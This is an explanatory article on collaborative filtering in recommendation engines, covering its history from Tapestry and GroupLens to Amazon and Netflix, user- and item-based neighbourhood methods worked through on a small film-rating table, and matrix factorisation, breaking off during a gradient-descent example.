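# Collaborative Filtering in Recommendation Engines: How It Works and How It Fails

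## What collaborative filtering is and what data it uses

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of other people. Shops, film and music services and social networks use it, usually with other methods, to choose what to show each visitor. It is based on the assumption that people who agreed before will probably agree again. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) built a system for recommending news articles around this assumption. If two people have given similar ratings to twenty films, and one of them loved a twenty-first, the other has a good chance of liking it too. This prediction requires no information about the film itself, such as its director, genre or length, so the same procedure works for songs, lawnmowers or newspaper articles, which the field calls *items*.

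The main alternative is content-based filtering, which matches descriptions of items to a person's interests. A reader who liked articles containing the word "football" gets more of them. Shardanand and Maes (1995), in *Social Information Filtering*, listed three weaknesses of this approach. First, it needs descriptions, and in 1995 computers could not extract useful ones from photographs or recordings, so people had to write them by hand. Second, it recommends more of what a person already likes and has no built-in way to find surprising items. Third, it cannot distinguish a well-written article from a bad one that uses the same words. Collaborative filtering avoids all three because it relies on people's judgements of quality. Software now describes pictures and sound tolerably well, so the first weakness matters much less. However, collaborative filtering cannot predict anything about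 an item that nobody has rated.

The assumption about agreement is an empirical claim, and Resnick and colleagues did not treat it as certain. They cited an earlier study by Robert Allen of five people's preferences among newswire articles, which found hardly any correlation between one person's tastes and another's, though a larger group might have contained some well-matched pairs. They also suspected that agreement depends on the subject, so two people might share a taste in technical articles but not in jokes. For that reason, their system kept separate records for each subject.

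### The rating matrix

Collaborative filtering starts from a table with one row per user and one column per item, the *rating matrix*. Each cell holds that user's opinion of that item, and a cell stays empty where there is no opinion on record. In this invented example, four people rate five films from 1 star (worst) to 5 (best):

| | *Alien* | *Blade Runner* | *Casablanca* | *Dirty Dancing* | *E.T.* |
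|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | none | none | 1 |

The task is to predict Ana's rating of *E.T.* The 17 known ratings average exactly 3, and the three people who rated *E.T.* gave it 2.67 on average, so a guess that ignores Ana's own ratings would be close to 3. Her ratings suggest she would like it more than that. Ben's ratings are never more than one star from hers, and he gave *E.T.* 5. Cleo tends to like what Ana dislikes, and she gave it 2, which is weak evidence that Ana would like it. Dev's ratings are harder to interpret because he prefers *Alien* to *Blade Runner* by one star, just as Ana does, but gave *E.T.* 1, and he and Ana have rated only two films in common. Any method needs a way to weight each person's ratings.

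A content-based filter would instead need someone to label *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *E.T.* as science fiction. It would then predict a high rating for Ana because she likes science fiction. By the same logic, it would predict a fairly good rating for Dev, which would be very inaccurate.

Only three of the twenty cells in this table are empty, which is unrealistic. The best-known real example is the data Netflix released in 2006 for a public prediction contest. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) lists 480,189 users and 17,770 films, which makes about 8.5 billion cells, of which 100,480,507 held a rating. The other 98.8% were empty, a property called *sparsity*. Netflix's full database at the time was even sparser, with over 1.9 billion ratings from over 11.7 million subscribers on more than 85,000 films, so roughly 0.2% of its cells were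 filled.

Sparsity matters because we can tell whether two users agree only if they have rated some of the same items. The average user in the contest data rated 209 films. If users picked films at random, two average users would share only two or three (209 × 209 / 17,770 ≈ 2.5). The overlap is usually larger because many people rate the same popular films. But the average overstates how many films most users rated, since five users rated more than 10,000 films each, while many rated fewer than five. Empty cells are also ambiguous. Ana may never have seen *E.T.*, or she may have seen it and not rated it.

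### Explicit and implicit feedback

The opinions in the cells are of two kinds. *Explicit feedback* is what people state, using stars, thumbs or marks out of ten. Shardanand and Maes had people rate music on a seven-point scale from "Pass the earplugs" to "BOOM! One of my FAVORITE few!" They chose seven points because survey research had found that more choices add little reliability. *Implicit feedback* is what a service infers from behaviour such as viewing, clicking, buying or replying. Resnick and colleagues' news-reading programs already recorded how long each person spent on an article, but the prediction software did not yet use these times.

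Explicit ratings take effort, and Resnick and colleagues pointed out that nobody has a selfish reason to make it, since each person does better by waiting for others to rate first. Behaviour can be recorded with no effort from the user, and there is far more of it. Its meaning is less clear, because a person can buy a book as a gift or leave a film running in an empty room. Still, there was early evidence that behaviour tracks opinion. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) cites a study in which eight people read 8,000 discussion messages, and the time they spent on a message correlated strongly with the rating they gave it.

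Stated opinions are noisy as well. Hill and colleagues asked 100 early users of their film recommender to rate the same list of films again six weeks after the first time. Twenty-two did, but three were excluded because their second answers were evidently copies of the first. For the remaining nineteen, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Under standard statistical theory, no prediction method's correlation with the reported ratings can then exceed the square root of 0.83, about 0.91. Nineteen volunteers give only a rough estimate, but any data of this sort has such a limit because people's ratings are partly whim, which no method can predict.

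The usual measure of error for predicted ratings is the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (predicted − actual)² )

Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. Two predictions that are off by 1 and 3 stars have an average error of 2, but an RMSE of √5, or about 2.24. In the table above, predicting 3 for each of the 17 known ratings gives an RMSE of √(40/17), or about 1.53. A method that doesn't get below 1.53 on these ratings is no more accurate than guessing 3 every time.

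### From office mail to film rental

The term "collaborative filtering" dates from 1992, when *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) described Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Readers could attach notes to documents, for example that one was particularly interesting, and other readers could filter by those notes. Tapestry could also use replies as implicit feedback. Someone with no time to follow a discussion group on Unix could ask for every message that Smith, Jones or O'Brien had answered, knowing that those three read everything and replied to the interesting messages. The software did not match people with similar tastes, so users had to know already whose replies were worth following.

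Two years later, GroupLens removed that requirement. It was built for Usenet, a worldwide collection of more than 8,000 discussion groups, where almost all readers complained about the amount of rubbish. Resnick and colleagues modified three existing news-reading programs so that readers could rate an article from 1 to 5 with a keystroke or a click. Rating servers, called Better Bit Bureaus, measured how closely each pair of readers had agreed in the past and used this to predict a personal score for each unread article. Readers did not need to know whose opinions lay behind a score, and raters could use pseudonyms. Only seven people took part in one trial, which tested an earlier design with signed endorsements, and only four in the other. The designers already worried that a few early low ratings could bury a good article, and that like-minded readers might close themselves off from everyone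 else.

Firmer evidence for the assumption came from two systems that strangers could use by e-mail. Ringo, which Shardanand and Maes built at the MIT Media Lab to recommend music, opened to the public in July 1994 and had 2,100 users by September. New users received a list of 125 artists, some of them the most frequently rated and the rest drawn at random, and rated the ones they knew. To test the system, Shardanand and Maes took the profiles of 1,000 people, hid 20% of the ratings and predicted them from the remainder. Guessing each artist's average score missed by 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. The best method of matching listeners missed by 1.1, a rather small gain. The gain was much larger for the ratings a recommender most needs to get right, those for artists that people loved or hated (6 and above, or 2 and below). For these, the average missed by 1.8 points and the matching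 method by 1.2. The method could predict 91% of the hidden ratings.

Hill and colleagues' film recommender at Bellcore, a telephone research company, had been collecting data since October 1993. By the time of their analysis it held more than 55,000 ratings of 1,750 films from 291 people. They held back a tenth of each person's ratings to test the system. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with those ratings, compared with 0.22 for the ratings of two nationally known film critics. The critics were at a disadvantage because they publish one verdict for everybody, but that is also the argument for a personal method. For films, at least, the result largely answers the doubt raised by Allen's five newswire readers. However, the data were unusually dense. The volunteers had rated 183 films each on average, which filled about 11% of the matrix, far more than in any commercial service.

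"Recommender system" became the common label after a 1997 article in *Communications of the ACM*, according to the workshop summary *ACM SIGIR'99* (1999). The term is broader than "collaborative filtering" because it also covers systems with no collaborative part.

Netflix adopted collaborative filtering when it still rented out DVDs by post. Widescreen Review's *Personalized Movie Recommendor Provides NetFlix Visitors With Highly Accurate Film Recommendations* (2000) dates the launch of its recommender, Cinematch, to 26 January of that year. In a press release three weeks later, Netflix (2000) described a technology that compared a customer's tastes with those of "like-minded" visitors, as GroupLens had done. Netflix (2007) later announced that subscribers could watch films on their computers. Until then the company knew which discs customers rented but little about what they did with them,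 so star ratings were its best evidence of taste. To judge changes to the service, it relied on *A/B tests*, live experiments in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a system. *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization*, by a former head of product there, credits much of the company's progress to the fast pace of these experiments.

### Retrieval and ranking in a present-day service

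A working service has to do more than predict one rating, as in Ana's case. It must fill a screen from a catalogue of millions of items in a fraction of a second, which is too little time to make a careful prediction for each one. Services therefore use a *retrieval* stage (also known as candidate generation) to quickly pick a few hundred plausible items, then a *ranking* stage to order those items with a slower model that uses more information. Retrieval is quick because the service prepares a compact numerical summary of every item in advance. When a user arrives, it looks up the items whose summaries are closest to the user's own.

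Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a system that used collaborative filtering with implicit feedback instead of star ratings. Its models used a person's history on the site to predict what that person would watch next. According to a blog digest of the same title (2016), the retrieval model chose hundreds of videos from millions, and training used hundreds of billions of examples.

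Recent systems still separate retrieval from ranking, but with more stages. In the systems that *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes, retrieval selects thousands of items from a catalogue on the scale of a billion, a lightweight "pre-ranking" model cuts them to hundreds, and a final model sets the order. Because it scores fewer items, the final model can use richer information, including data on how the user relates to each item. *UniRec* (2026) describes a commercial service that narrows about 500 candidates per request to about ten that the user sees. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports that YouTube still runs a retrieval model alongside separate ranking models for the home page and the page where a video is playing. The ranker for the playing page takes into account the current video as well as the user's watch history.

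The drawback of splitting the work is that ranking can only order what retrieval passes on. If retrieval misses *E.T.*, Ana won't see it, even if the ranking model would have predicted her rating perfectly. Companies often reduce this risk by running many retrieval methods in parallel and pooling the results. The Russian company Yandex used more than 15 in a service that it judges by listening time. *Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, 2026) replaced them all, along with the pre-ranking stage, with a single model and compared the two systems in a seven-day A/B test. Total listening time was 0.25% higher with the new model, a difference small enough to be chance. This was a good result for the engineers, because a far simpler system produced about the same amount of listening. But a slow change in listening habits would hardly show up in a week.

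## Predicting from similar users and similar items

The simplest way to predict a missing rating in the matrix is to average known ratings that should resemble it, as *neighbourhood methods* do. A *user-based* method predicts Ana's rating of *E.T.* from the ratings that people with similar tastes gave it, while an *item-based* method uses Ana's own ratings of similar films. Here "similar" means that the same people liked the films, whatever their genre or director. GroupLens and Ringo were user-based, and Amazon later became the best-known example of the item-based approach. The arithmetic is easy to do by hand on the small table of film ratings.

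### Matching users

The GroupLens method of Resnick and colleagues starts by measuring how closely Ana's ratings agree with each other person's. The usual measure is the *Pearson correlation*, which runs from −1 (opposite tastes) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement):

similarity(Ana, Ben) = Σ (A − mean A)(B − mean B) / √( Σ (A − mean A)² × Σ (B − mean B)² )

A and B are Ana's and Ben's ratings of the same film, and every sum and mean covers only the films both have rated. Ana and Ben have both rated four films, and each averages 3 stars on them. Ana's deviations from her mean are +2 for *Alien*, +1 for *Blade Runner*, −2 for *Casablanca* and −1 for *Dirty Dancing*. Ben's, in the same order, are +1, +2, −1 and −2. The products of their deviations on each film add up to 8, and each person's squared deviations add up to 10, so the correlation is 8/√(10 × 10), or 0.8. The same calculation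 gives −0.9 for Cleo and 1.0 for Dev.

The program then picks the *neighbours*, usually the people with the highest similarities among those who have rated the film in question. Three people have rated *E.T.*, so here they can all take part. The prediction starts from Ana's own mean and adds a weighted average of how far each neighbour's rating of *E.T.* lies from that neighbour's mean:

prediction = Ana's mean + Σ similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's mean) / Σ |similarity|

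| | Similarity to Ana | Films shared with Ana | Mean over those films | Rating of *E.T.* | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Cleo | −0.9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Dev | 1.0 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

Using only Ben and Cleo, the predicted rating is 3 + (0.8 × 2 + 0.9 × 1)/1.7, or 4.47 stars. Cleo's low rating raises the prediction because she usually dislikes what Ana likes. The vertical bars in the formula make negative similarities positive. Without them, the divisor would be 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.1, and Ana's predicted rating would be −22 stars. Many systems leave out neighbours with negative similarities. If Ana's did, only Ben would remain of the two, and the prediction would be 5 stars.

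Working with deviations instead of raw stars removes differences in how people use the scale. Resnick and colleagues gave the example of two perfectly correlated users, one of whom gives only 3 to 5 stars and the other only 1 to 3. A 5 from the first becomes a prediction of 3 for the second. A user who misreads the scale and gives the best articles a 1 does no harm either, because that user's correlations turn negative and the method reverses the ratings. The researchers could therefore give users a very simple instruction: "assign the rating you wish GroupLens had predicted for this article."

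GroupLens computed each neighbour's mean over the shared items only, as here. Many later versions use every item the neighbour has rated, which gives Ben a mean of 3.4 and Cleo a mean of 2.8. With the similarities unchanged, their combined prediction falls from 4.47 to 4.18.

### When two people share only a few ratings

Dev's similarity of 1.0 is the highest in the table but the least trustworthy, because he and Ana have rated only *Alien* and *Blade Runner* in common. Unless one person gave both films the same rating, which makes the correlation undefined, a correlation over two films is always 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. On these two films, anyone who rated *Alien* even slightly higher than *Blade Runner* would match Ana perfectly. Adding Dev at full weight lowers her prediction from 4.47 to exactly 3.00, her own mean, as if the ratings of *E.T.* held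 no information.

Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues proposed the standard correction in *An Algorithmic Framework for Performing Collaborative Filtering* (1999). It multiplies each similarity by a factor that grows with the number of shared items. For Ana, a reasonable factor is the share of her four films that the other person has rated. Ben and Cleo keep their full weight, Dev's falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the prediction becomes 3 + (1.6 + 0.9 − 1.25)/2.2, or 3.57.

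An invented table can't show whether 3.57 is a better prediction than 4.47. In *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002) used 100,000 real ratings by 943 people on MovieLens, a film-recommendation website that their group runs for research. They hid ten ratings from each person and predicted them. Users often had neighbours whose very high correlations rested on three to five films, and these neighbours were frequently terrible predictors. When two people shared *n* films, the correction multiplied their correlation by *n*/50 if *n* was below 50 and otherwise left it unchanged. This clearly reduced the error. Cut-offs above 50 added little, but a cut-off of 10 made the predictions worse than no correction. The researchers suggested, plausibly, that 10 was too low to remove the worst false matches,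 but they did not test this.

The correction only moves weight from poorly supported neighbours to better supported ones. In Ana's case, the factors 4/50, 4/50 and 2/50 also give 3.57, because the similarities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so any common factor cancels. If all of Ana's neighbours shared only two films with her, the correction would not change the prediction. The remedy is to pull the result itself towards a safe value. In *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, Koren and Bell did this for a film's average rating by dividing the sum of its deviations from the overall mean by the number of ratings plus 25. A film with five ratings that average one star above the mean then counts as only 0.17 stars above it.

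Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, tried another approach called default voting. They computed the correlation over every item that either person had rated and filled each gap with a neutral or slightly negative value. They also added 10,000 imaginary items on which the two people agreed. Correlation needs something like this when the data are visits or purchases, because every recorded value is then a 1, and correlation is undefined when the values don't vary.

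### Matching items

In *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues (2001), from the same research group, compared items (the columns of the rating matrix) instead of users (the rows). Two films are similar if the people who rated both tended to like both or dislike both.

A common similarity measure in text search is the *cosine*, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the angle between them. Raw star ratings don't suit it, because they are all positive and so the arrows all point roughly the same way. Over their four shared films, Ana and Cleo have a cosine of 0.59, which looks like fair agreement between two people with opposite tastes. Comparing films has the further difficulty that each pair of ratings comes from a different person, and some people are more generous than others. Sarwar and colleagues dealt with both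 problems by using the *adjusted cosine*, which subtracts each person's mean first:

similarity(film 1, film 2) = Σ (d₁ × d₂) / √( Σ d₁² × Σ d₂² )

Here d₁ and d₂ are one person's ratings of the two films, each minus that person's mean over all the films they rated, and the sums run over the people who rated both. The means are 3 for Ana, 3.4 for Ben, 2.8 for Cleo and 2.67 for Dev. For *E.T.* and *Dirty Dancing*, Ben's deviations are +1.6 and −2.4, and Cleo's are −0.8 and +1.2. Both times, the second deviation is −1.5 times the first, so the similarity is exactly −1.

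| | Similarity to *E.T.* | People who rated both | Ana's deviation from her mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | −0.15 | 3 | +2 |
| *Blade Runner* | 0.58 | 3 | +1 |
| *Casablanca* | −0.86 | 2 | −2 |
| *Dirty Dancing* | −1.00 | 2 | −1 |

The prediction weights Ana's own deviations by these similarities, giving 3 + (−0.31 + 0.58 + 1.72 + 1.00)/2.59 = 4.15 stars. Sarwar and colleagues' published formula weights her raw ratings instead. They wrote that dividing by the sum of the similarities keeps the result on the rating scale, but this is true only when the similarities are positive. Ana's table has three negative similarities, and their formula gives −0.50 stars.

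The prediction of 4.15 rests on little data, though it looks confident. About nine tenths of the upward adjustment comes from *Casablanca* and *Dirty Dancing*, whose similarities to *E.T.* are based on only two people, Ben and Cleo. Using only *Alien* and *Blade Runner* lowers the prediction to 3.37. Dev's ratings cause trouble here too. Ben and Cleo each rated *Alien* and *E.T.* on the same side of their own averages, but Dev liked *Alien* and hated *E.T.*, and his ratings alone make the similarity between the two films negative. Small overlaps harm both methods, and the same correction can help both.

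### Amazon and the case for matching products

Real shops seldom have to compare products that share only two raters, because they usually have far more customers than products. The average film in the Netflix contest data had about 5,650 ratings. If people chose films at random, two average films would share about 67 raters, while two average users would share only two or three films. Similarities between films are therefore based on much more evidence than similarities between users, and they change slowly because one more rating has little effect.

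Comparing items also involves far fewer pairs than comparing users. In *Recommendation Algorithms*, Chivukula, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026) timed the search for similar users on Netflix's data with an ordinary desktop processor. It took 8.88 seconds per user on average, which comes to 41.6 days for all 405,041 users in their training data. Compressing each user's ratings to 500 numbers raised the estimate to 57 days, because the compressed lists had no empty cells to skip. They had no such difficulty with films, since some 17,000 films make about 150 million pairs, against 82 billion pairs of users. More machines would shorten the computation, but Netflix's contest data are small by the standards of a large shop, and tastes change while the computation runs.

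Amazon faced this problem in the late 1990s. In *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003), Linden, Smith and York described a shop with more than 29 million customers, several million products and at most half a second to produce a list of recommendations. That was too little time to compare each visitor with every other customer, and the shortcuts they considered all made the recommendations worse. If the program searches only a sample of customers, the neighbours it finds are less similar to the visitor. If it searches only one department, it can recommend only from that department. If it leaves out the least popular products, it can never recommend them.

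Amazon computed the similarities between products in advance. For each product in the catalogue, its program looks up every customer who bought it and records every other product those customers bought. It then computes a similarity for each recorded pair. Most pairs of products have no buyer in common, so the program skips them. In the worst case, the work grows with the number of customers times the square of the number of products. Linden, Smith and York found that in practice it grows roughly with customers times products, since most customers buy few products.

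For purchases, the cosine is the number of people who bought both items divided by the square root of the two items' buyer counts multiplied together. Suppose 100 people bought a tent, 400 bought a camping stove and 50 bought both. The similarity is 50/√(100 × 400), or 0.25. If 50 of the tent buyers had also bought a best-selling novel with 10,000 buyers, the similarity between the tent and the novel would be only 0.05. Without the division, the novel would score as high as the stove, and best-sellers would be recommended alongside many unrelated items.

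When a customer visits, the program only has to look up the products similar to those the customer has bought or rated, combine the lists and show the best of them. The time this takes depends on the length of the customer's history, not on the number of customers or products. A new purchase affects the recommendations at once, even though the table of similar products may be hours old. Linden, Smith and York reported good recommendations from as few as two or three purchases. They also wrote that shoppers clicked and bought far more often from recommendations than from banner advertisements or best-seller lists. They gave no figures for either claim, and as evidence of quality they relied on Sarwar and colleagues' film experiment. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, item histories did better than customer histories in the company's own tests,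 in both recommendation quality and speed.

The method lasted, and when the journal that published the 2003 article turned twenty, its editors gave the article their first "Test of Time" award (Linden, 2017, *Two decades of Amazon.com recommendations*). In a retrospective for the occasion, quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, Smith and Linden wrote that the method scaled to hundreds of millions of users and tens of millions of items without sampling. By then other companies had adapted it for videos and news. News is difficult for the method because articles appear by the thousand and lose their interest within days. The articles change faster than the readers, so a table of similar articles may be out of date before enough people have read them.

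### What the early comparisons measured

Breese and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran the first broad comparison of collaborative filtering methods. They used three datasets: visits to sections of Microsoft's website, two weeks of American television viewing, and film ratings from 0 to 5 on a site called EachMovie. They compared the user-based method, using either correlation or cosine similarity, with two statistical models. One model sorted people into a few types, and the other, a Bayesian network, predicted each item from a short decision tree of other items. In some runs they gave the methods all but one of a test user's ratings or visits, and in others only two, five or ten.

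The score for a ranked list was based on the assumption that each item is less likely to be seen than the one above it, and a list with everything the person liked at the top scored 100. When the methods were given all but one of a user's items, the user-based method with correlation scored 39.5 on television and 23.2 on films. Recommending the most popular items to everyone scored 13.9 on each. On the website, the lead was proportionally smaller, at 63.6 against 49.8. Correlation and the Bayesian network were each best, or tied for best, in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset, scoring method and number of known items. The network did better with plenty of data about the user. With only two known films, it scored 28.6, below both correlation at 41.6 and the popularity list at 30.8.

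Correlation did less well at predicting the star ratings themselves. Its average error was 0.99 when all but one of a user's ratings were known. With only two known, its error rose to 1.26, worse than the 1.13 of the model that sorted people into types. A few ratings are enough to place someone in a broad group but not to find their closest matches among thousands of users.

Herlocker and colleagues (2002) tested each part of the user-based method separately. Correlation was hard to beat as a similarity measure. With 60 neighbours, correlating the star ratings gave an error of 0.752. Using their rank order instead gave practically the same error, 0.753, and took longer to compute. Ringo's original measure, the average squared difference between two people's ratings, gave 0.760.

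The number of neighbours mattered more, at least at the low end:

| Neighbours | 5 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in stars | 0.784 | 0.761 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.753 |

Five neighbours are too few for their individual quirks to average out. Neighbours beyond the first 20 are less and less like the user, but they do little harm because their weights are low. Herlocker and colleagues recommended using 20 to 50 neighbours for most purposes.

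Consulting only people whose similarity passes some threshold, as Ringo did, never helped on the MovieLens data. With a threshold of 0.5, the system could predict only 15% of the hidden ratings, with an average error of 0.784. Without the threshold, the error on the same ratings was 0.686. Distant neighbours evidently carry some information, and the formula already gives them little weight.

Agreement about a film everybody likes is weak evidence of shared taste, so two studies tried giving more weight to more informative items. Breese and colleagues gave more weight to rarely rated items, which cut the error of correlation on star ratings by 6.5% and improved the ranked lists by 1.5%. Herlocker and colleagues gave more weight to films that divide opinion. They expected an improvement but found none, and suggested that their scheme ignored the most informative case, a user who disagrees with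 the popular view.

In their tests, about three fifths of the improvement over a plain average came from allowing for how people use the rating scale, rather than from matching people. Predicting each film's average rating for everyone gave an error of 0.835. Adding the film's average deviation to the user's own mean, which corrects for generous and strict raters without using neighbours, reduced the error to 0.784. The best version in their test of neighbourhood sizes reached 0.751. These averages hide some of the benefit of matching, since Shardanand and Maes had found that it helped most with artists people loved or hated. Still, beating the plain average isn't enough to show that a system's neighbours improve its predictions.

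Sarwar and colleagues compared the item-based and user-based methods on 100,000 MovieLens ratings, learning from 80% and predicting the rest. They let the user-based method consider every possible neighbour, regardless of computing time. With 60 neighbours, its average error was 0.732 stars, against 0.726 for the item-based method. The item-based method had the lower error at every neighbourhood size and data density they tried, but they acknowledged that the gap was not large, and it is probably too small to justify replacing a shop's existing software.

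Item-based filtering predicts faster when it stores similarities for only the films most like each film. In one test, storing the closest 50, or 3% of the catalogue, raised the prediction error from 0.726 to 0.738. With 100 stored, the program made 21,505 predictions per second on a 600 MHz computer, compared with 550 when it used all the similarities. Measuring similarity with adjusted cosine also gave a clearly lower error than plain cosine or correlation. Later methods learn the weights between items from the data by regression instead of taking them from a formula.

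These film results all come from people who rate a lot. The MovieLens data included only people with at least 20 ratings, and 6.3% of the cells in its user-film matrix contained ratings, about five times the share in the Netflix contest data. Herlocker and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to books and music but did not yet have evidence for this.

### Explaining a recommendation

A neighbourhood method can explain each suggestion because every prediction is a sum of a few visible parts. Item-based explanations are easier to use. If Ana is told "You liked *Blade Runner*", she remembers the film and can judge the reason, and she can correct her rating if she gave it 4 stars by mistake. By 2003, Amazon had a page where customers could see why it had recommended a product and rate their earlier purchases. A user-based explanation would be that Ben, who usually agrees with Ana,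 gave *E.T.* 5 stars. This means little to someone who has never met Ben, and naming him would reveal what he watches.

The true reason for a recommendation can confuse users. The largest part of Ana's item-based prediction for *E.T.* comes from her dislike of *Casablanca*, and "recommended because you hated *Casablanca*" would puzzle most people. Purchase data avoid this problem because they don't record dislikes, but this also means the system can't learn from dislikes.

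### Where the neighbours run out

Both methods fail when there is too little overlap, which is usual in a large catalogue. Sarwar and colleagues pointed out that even an active customer may have bought well under 1% of the items in a shop. In a shop with 2 million books, 1% is 20,000 books. In Breese and colleagues' website data, half of the users had visited three sections or fewer. Filling the gaps with default values can hide the problem, but the similarity scores are then based mostly on guesses.

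The method also fails for people who have plenty of ratings but agree with nobody, whom researchers call *grey sheep*. Suppose Ana's correlation with every other user were about 0.1. The formula divides by the sum of the similarities, so ten weak neighbours would count for as much in total as ten strong ones. Ana's prediction would be her own mean rating adjusted by the crowd's opinion of the film, and nothing on the screen would show how little it reflected her taste. Even in the full MovieLens database, with about 80,000 users, Herlocker and colleagues found few exceptionally high correlations between people who had rated more than 20 films in common. A larger crowd gives an unusual person a better chance of a match, but searching it takes more computation. The formula also cannot distinguish a real match from a fake account that someone has filled with copied ratings.

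The remaining weakness also affects ordinary users. Suppose a fifth person, Eva, has rated none of the films Ana has rated, but agrees closely with Ben on fifty others. Ana also agrees with Ben, so there is reason to think Eva's opinions are relevant to Ana. A neighbourhood method can't use them, because it compares two people only through items both have rated, and Ana and Eva have none in common.

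## Predicting ratings by matrix factorisation

*Matrix factorisation* can use Eva's ratings to help predict Ana's. It gives every user and every film a short list of learned numbers, called *latent factors*, and predicts a rating from the user's list and the film's. Eva's ratings help set the numbers for the films she has seen. Ben has rated many of those films as well as Ana's, so his ratings link all of them to the same factors. If Eva then rates a film that neither Ana nor Ben has seen, her rating affects that film's numbers and therefore Ana's predicted rating for it.

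### Averages and biases

The model starts with the average of all known ratings, written μ, which is 3 in the small table and about 3.6 in the Netflix contest data. It then adds two corrections, called *biases*. The user's bias measures how generous or strict that person is, and the film's bias measures how much better or worse than average people rate it:

prediction = μ + user bias + film bias

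Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, gave the example of Joe, a critical viewer who rates films 0.3 stars below the average. If the average is 3.7 and *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more, the estimate for Joe is 3.9. In the small table, *E.T.* has a bias of −0.33 because its three ratings average 2.67. Ana's bias is 0 because her ratings are neither high nor low overall after allowing for each film's average. The biases alone therefore predict 2.67 stars for Ana, well below the 4.47 and 4.15 that came from comparing users and films.

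Real ratings contain a lot of bias. Feuerverger and colleagues tested the simplest predictions on ratings that Netflix had set aside for checking. Predicting 3.6 every time gave an RMSE of 1.13, and predicting each film's average gave 1.05. Adding a user correction and a film correction, each calculated as a simple average, gave 0.9945, and fitting all the corrections together gave 0.9841. Fitting them together helps because simple averages are too high for films rated mostly by generous people, and they make people who watch only good films look more generous than they are.

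These predictions can fall outside the rating scale, since the prediction for a generous user and a popular film may exceed 5 stars. Capping predictions at 5 easily fixes this. A more serious limitation is that biases alone rank films in the same order for everybody.

### Adding the factors

To predict differences in taste, the model adds the *dot product* of the user's factors and the film's. This means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

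prediction = μ + user bias + film bias + (user factors · film factors)

Suppose the model uses two factors. Ana's are (0.8, 0.4) and *Alien*'s are (1.0, 0.5), so their dot product is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the mean rating is 3 and all biases are zero, the model predicts 4 stars. If *Casablanca* has factors (−1.0, 0.5), its dot product with Ana's is −0.6 and the prediction is 2.4.

In *Interview with Simon Funk* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2007), Funk, the contestant who made this method popular, explains it by imagining that one factor measures action. Each film has a number for how much action it contains, and each user has a number for how much they like action. The product of the two numbers is that factor's contribution to the predicted rating, and the contributions of all the factors are added together. The program learns both sets of numbers from the ratings, and nobody decides beforehand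 that a factor should stand for action.

### Why the empty cells need special treatment

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD), a standard tool from algebra, does almost the same job on a complete table. For any chosen number of factors, it finds the lists whose dot products match the table with the smallest total squared error. But it needs a value in every cell, so some early systems filled the gaps with guesses first. Netflix's data would need 8.4 billion guesses alongside only 100 million real ratings. SVD gives every cell equal weight, so the factors would mainly reproduce the guesses. The calculation would also be far larger than necessary.

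The contestants instead fitted the factors to the known ratings only. They still called this "SVD", which causes confusion to this day.

Ignoring the gaps creates another problem, *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training data closely but predicts new ratings badly. With 200 factors, Netflix's users and films need about 100 million numbers, roughly one for every known rating. Takács, Pilászy and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable Collaborative Filtering Approaches for Large Recommender Systems* (2009) that the danger is greatest for users who have rated no more films than there are factors. Dev has rated three films, so a model with three factors can nearly always fit his ratings exactly, whatever his tastes are, but its predictions for other films may be absurd.

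The remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty on large numbers. The program looks for the biases and factors that minimise this total:

Σ (rating − prediction)² + λ × Σ (user bias² + film bias² + user factors² + film factors²)

The first sum covers only the known ratings. The second covers every learned number, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. A large factor now lowers the total only if it reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty, so three ratings are too few to produce extreme numbers for Dev. Researchers choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions of ratings they have held back.

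### Two ways to fit the model

*Stochastic gradient descent* works through the known ratings one at a time. For each rating, the program makes a prediction, finds the error (the actual rating minus the prediction) and slightly changes the numbers that produced it:

new user factor = user factor + step size × (error × film factor − penalty × user factor)

new film factor = film factor + step size × (error × user factor − penalty × film factor)

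Each update multiplies the error by the other side's factor because a user's number affects the prediction more when the film's matching number is large. The slope of the squared error determines the direction of each change, and the second term pulls every number towards zero.

Ana gave *Alien* 5 stars and the model predicted 4.0, so the error is 1.0. Let the step size and the penalty both be 0.1. Her first factor becomes 0.8 + 0.1 × (1.0 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.892. The same rule, always applied to the old values, gives these results:

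| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's factors | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.892, 0.446) |
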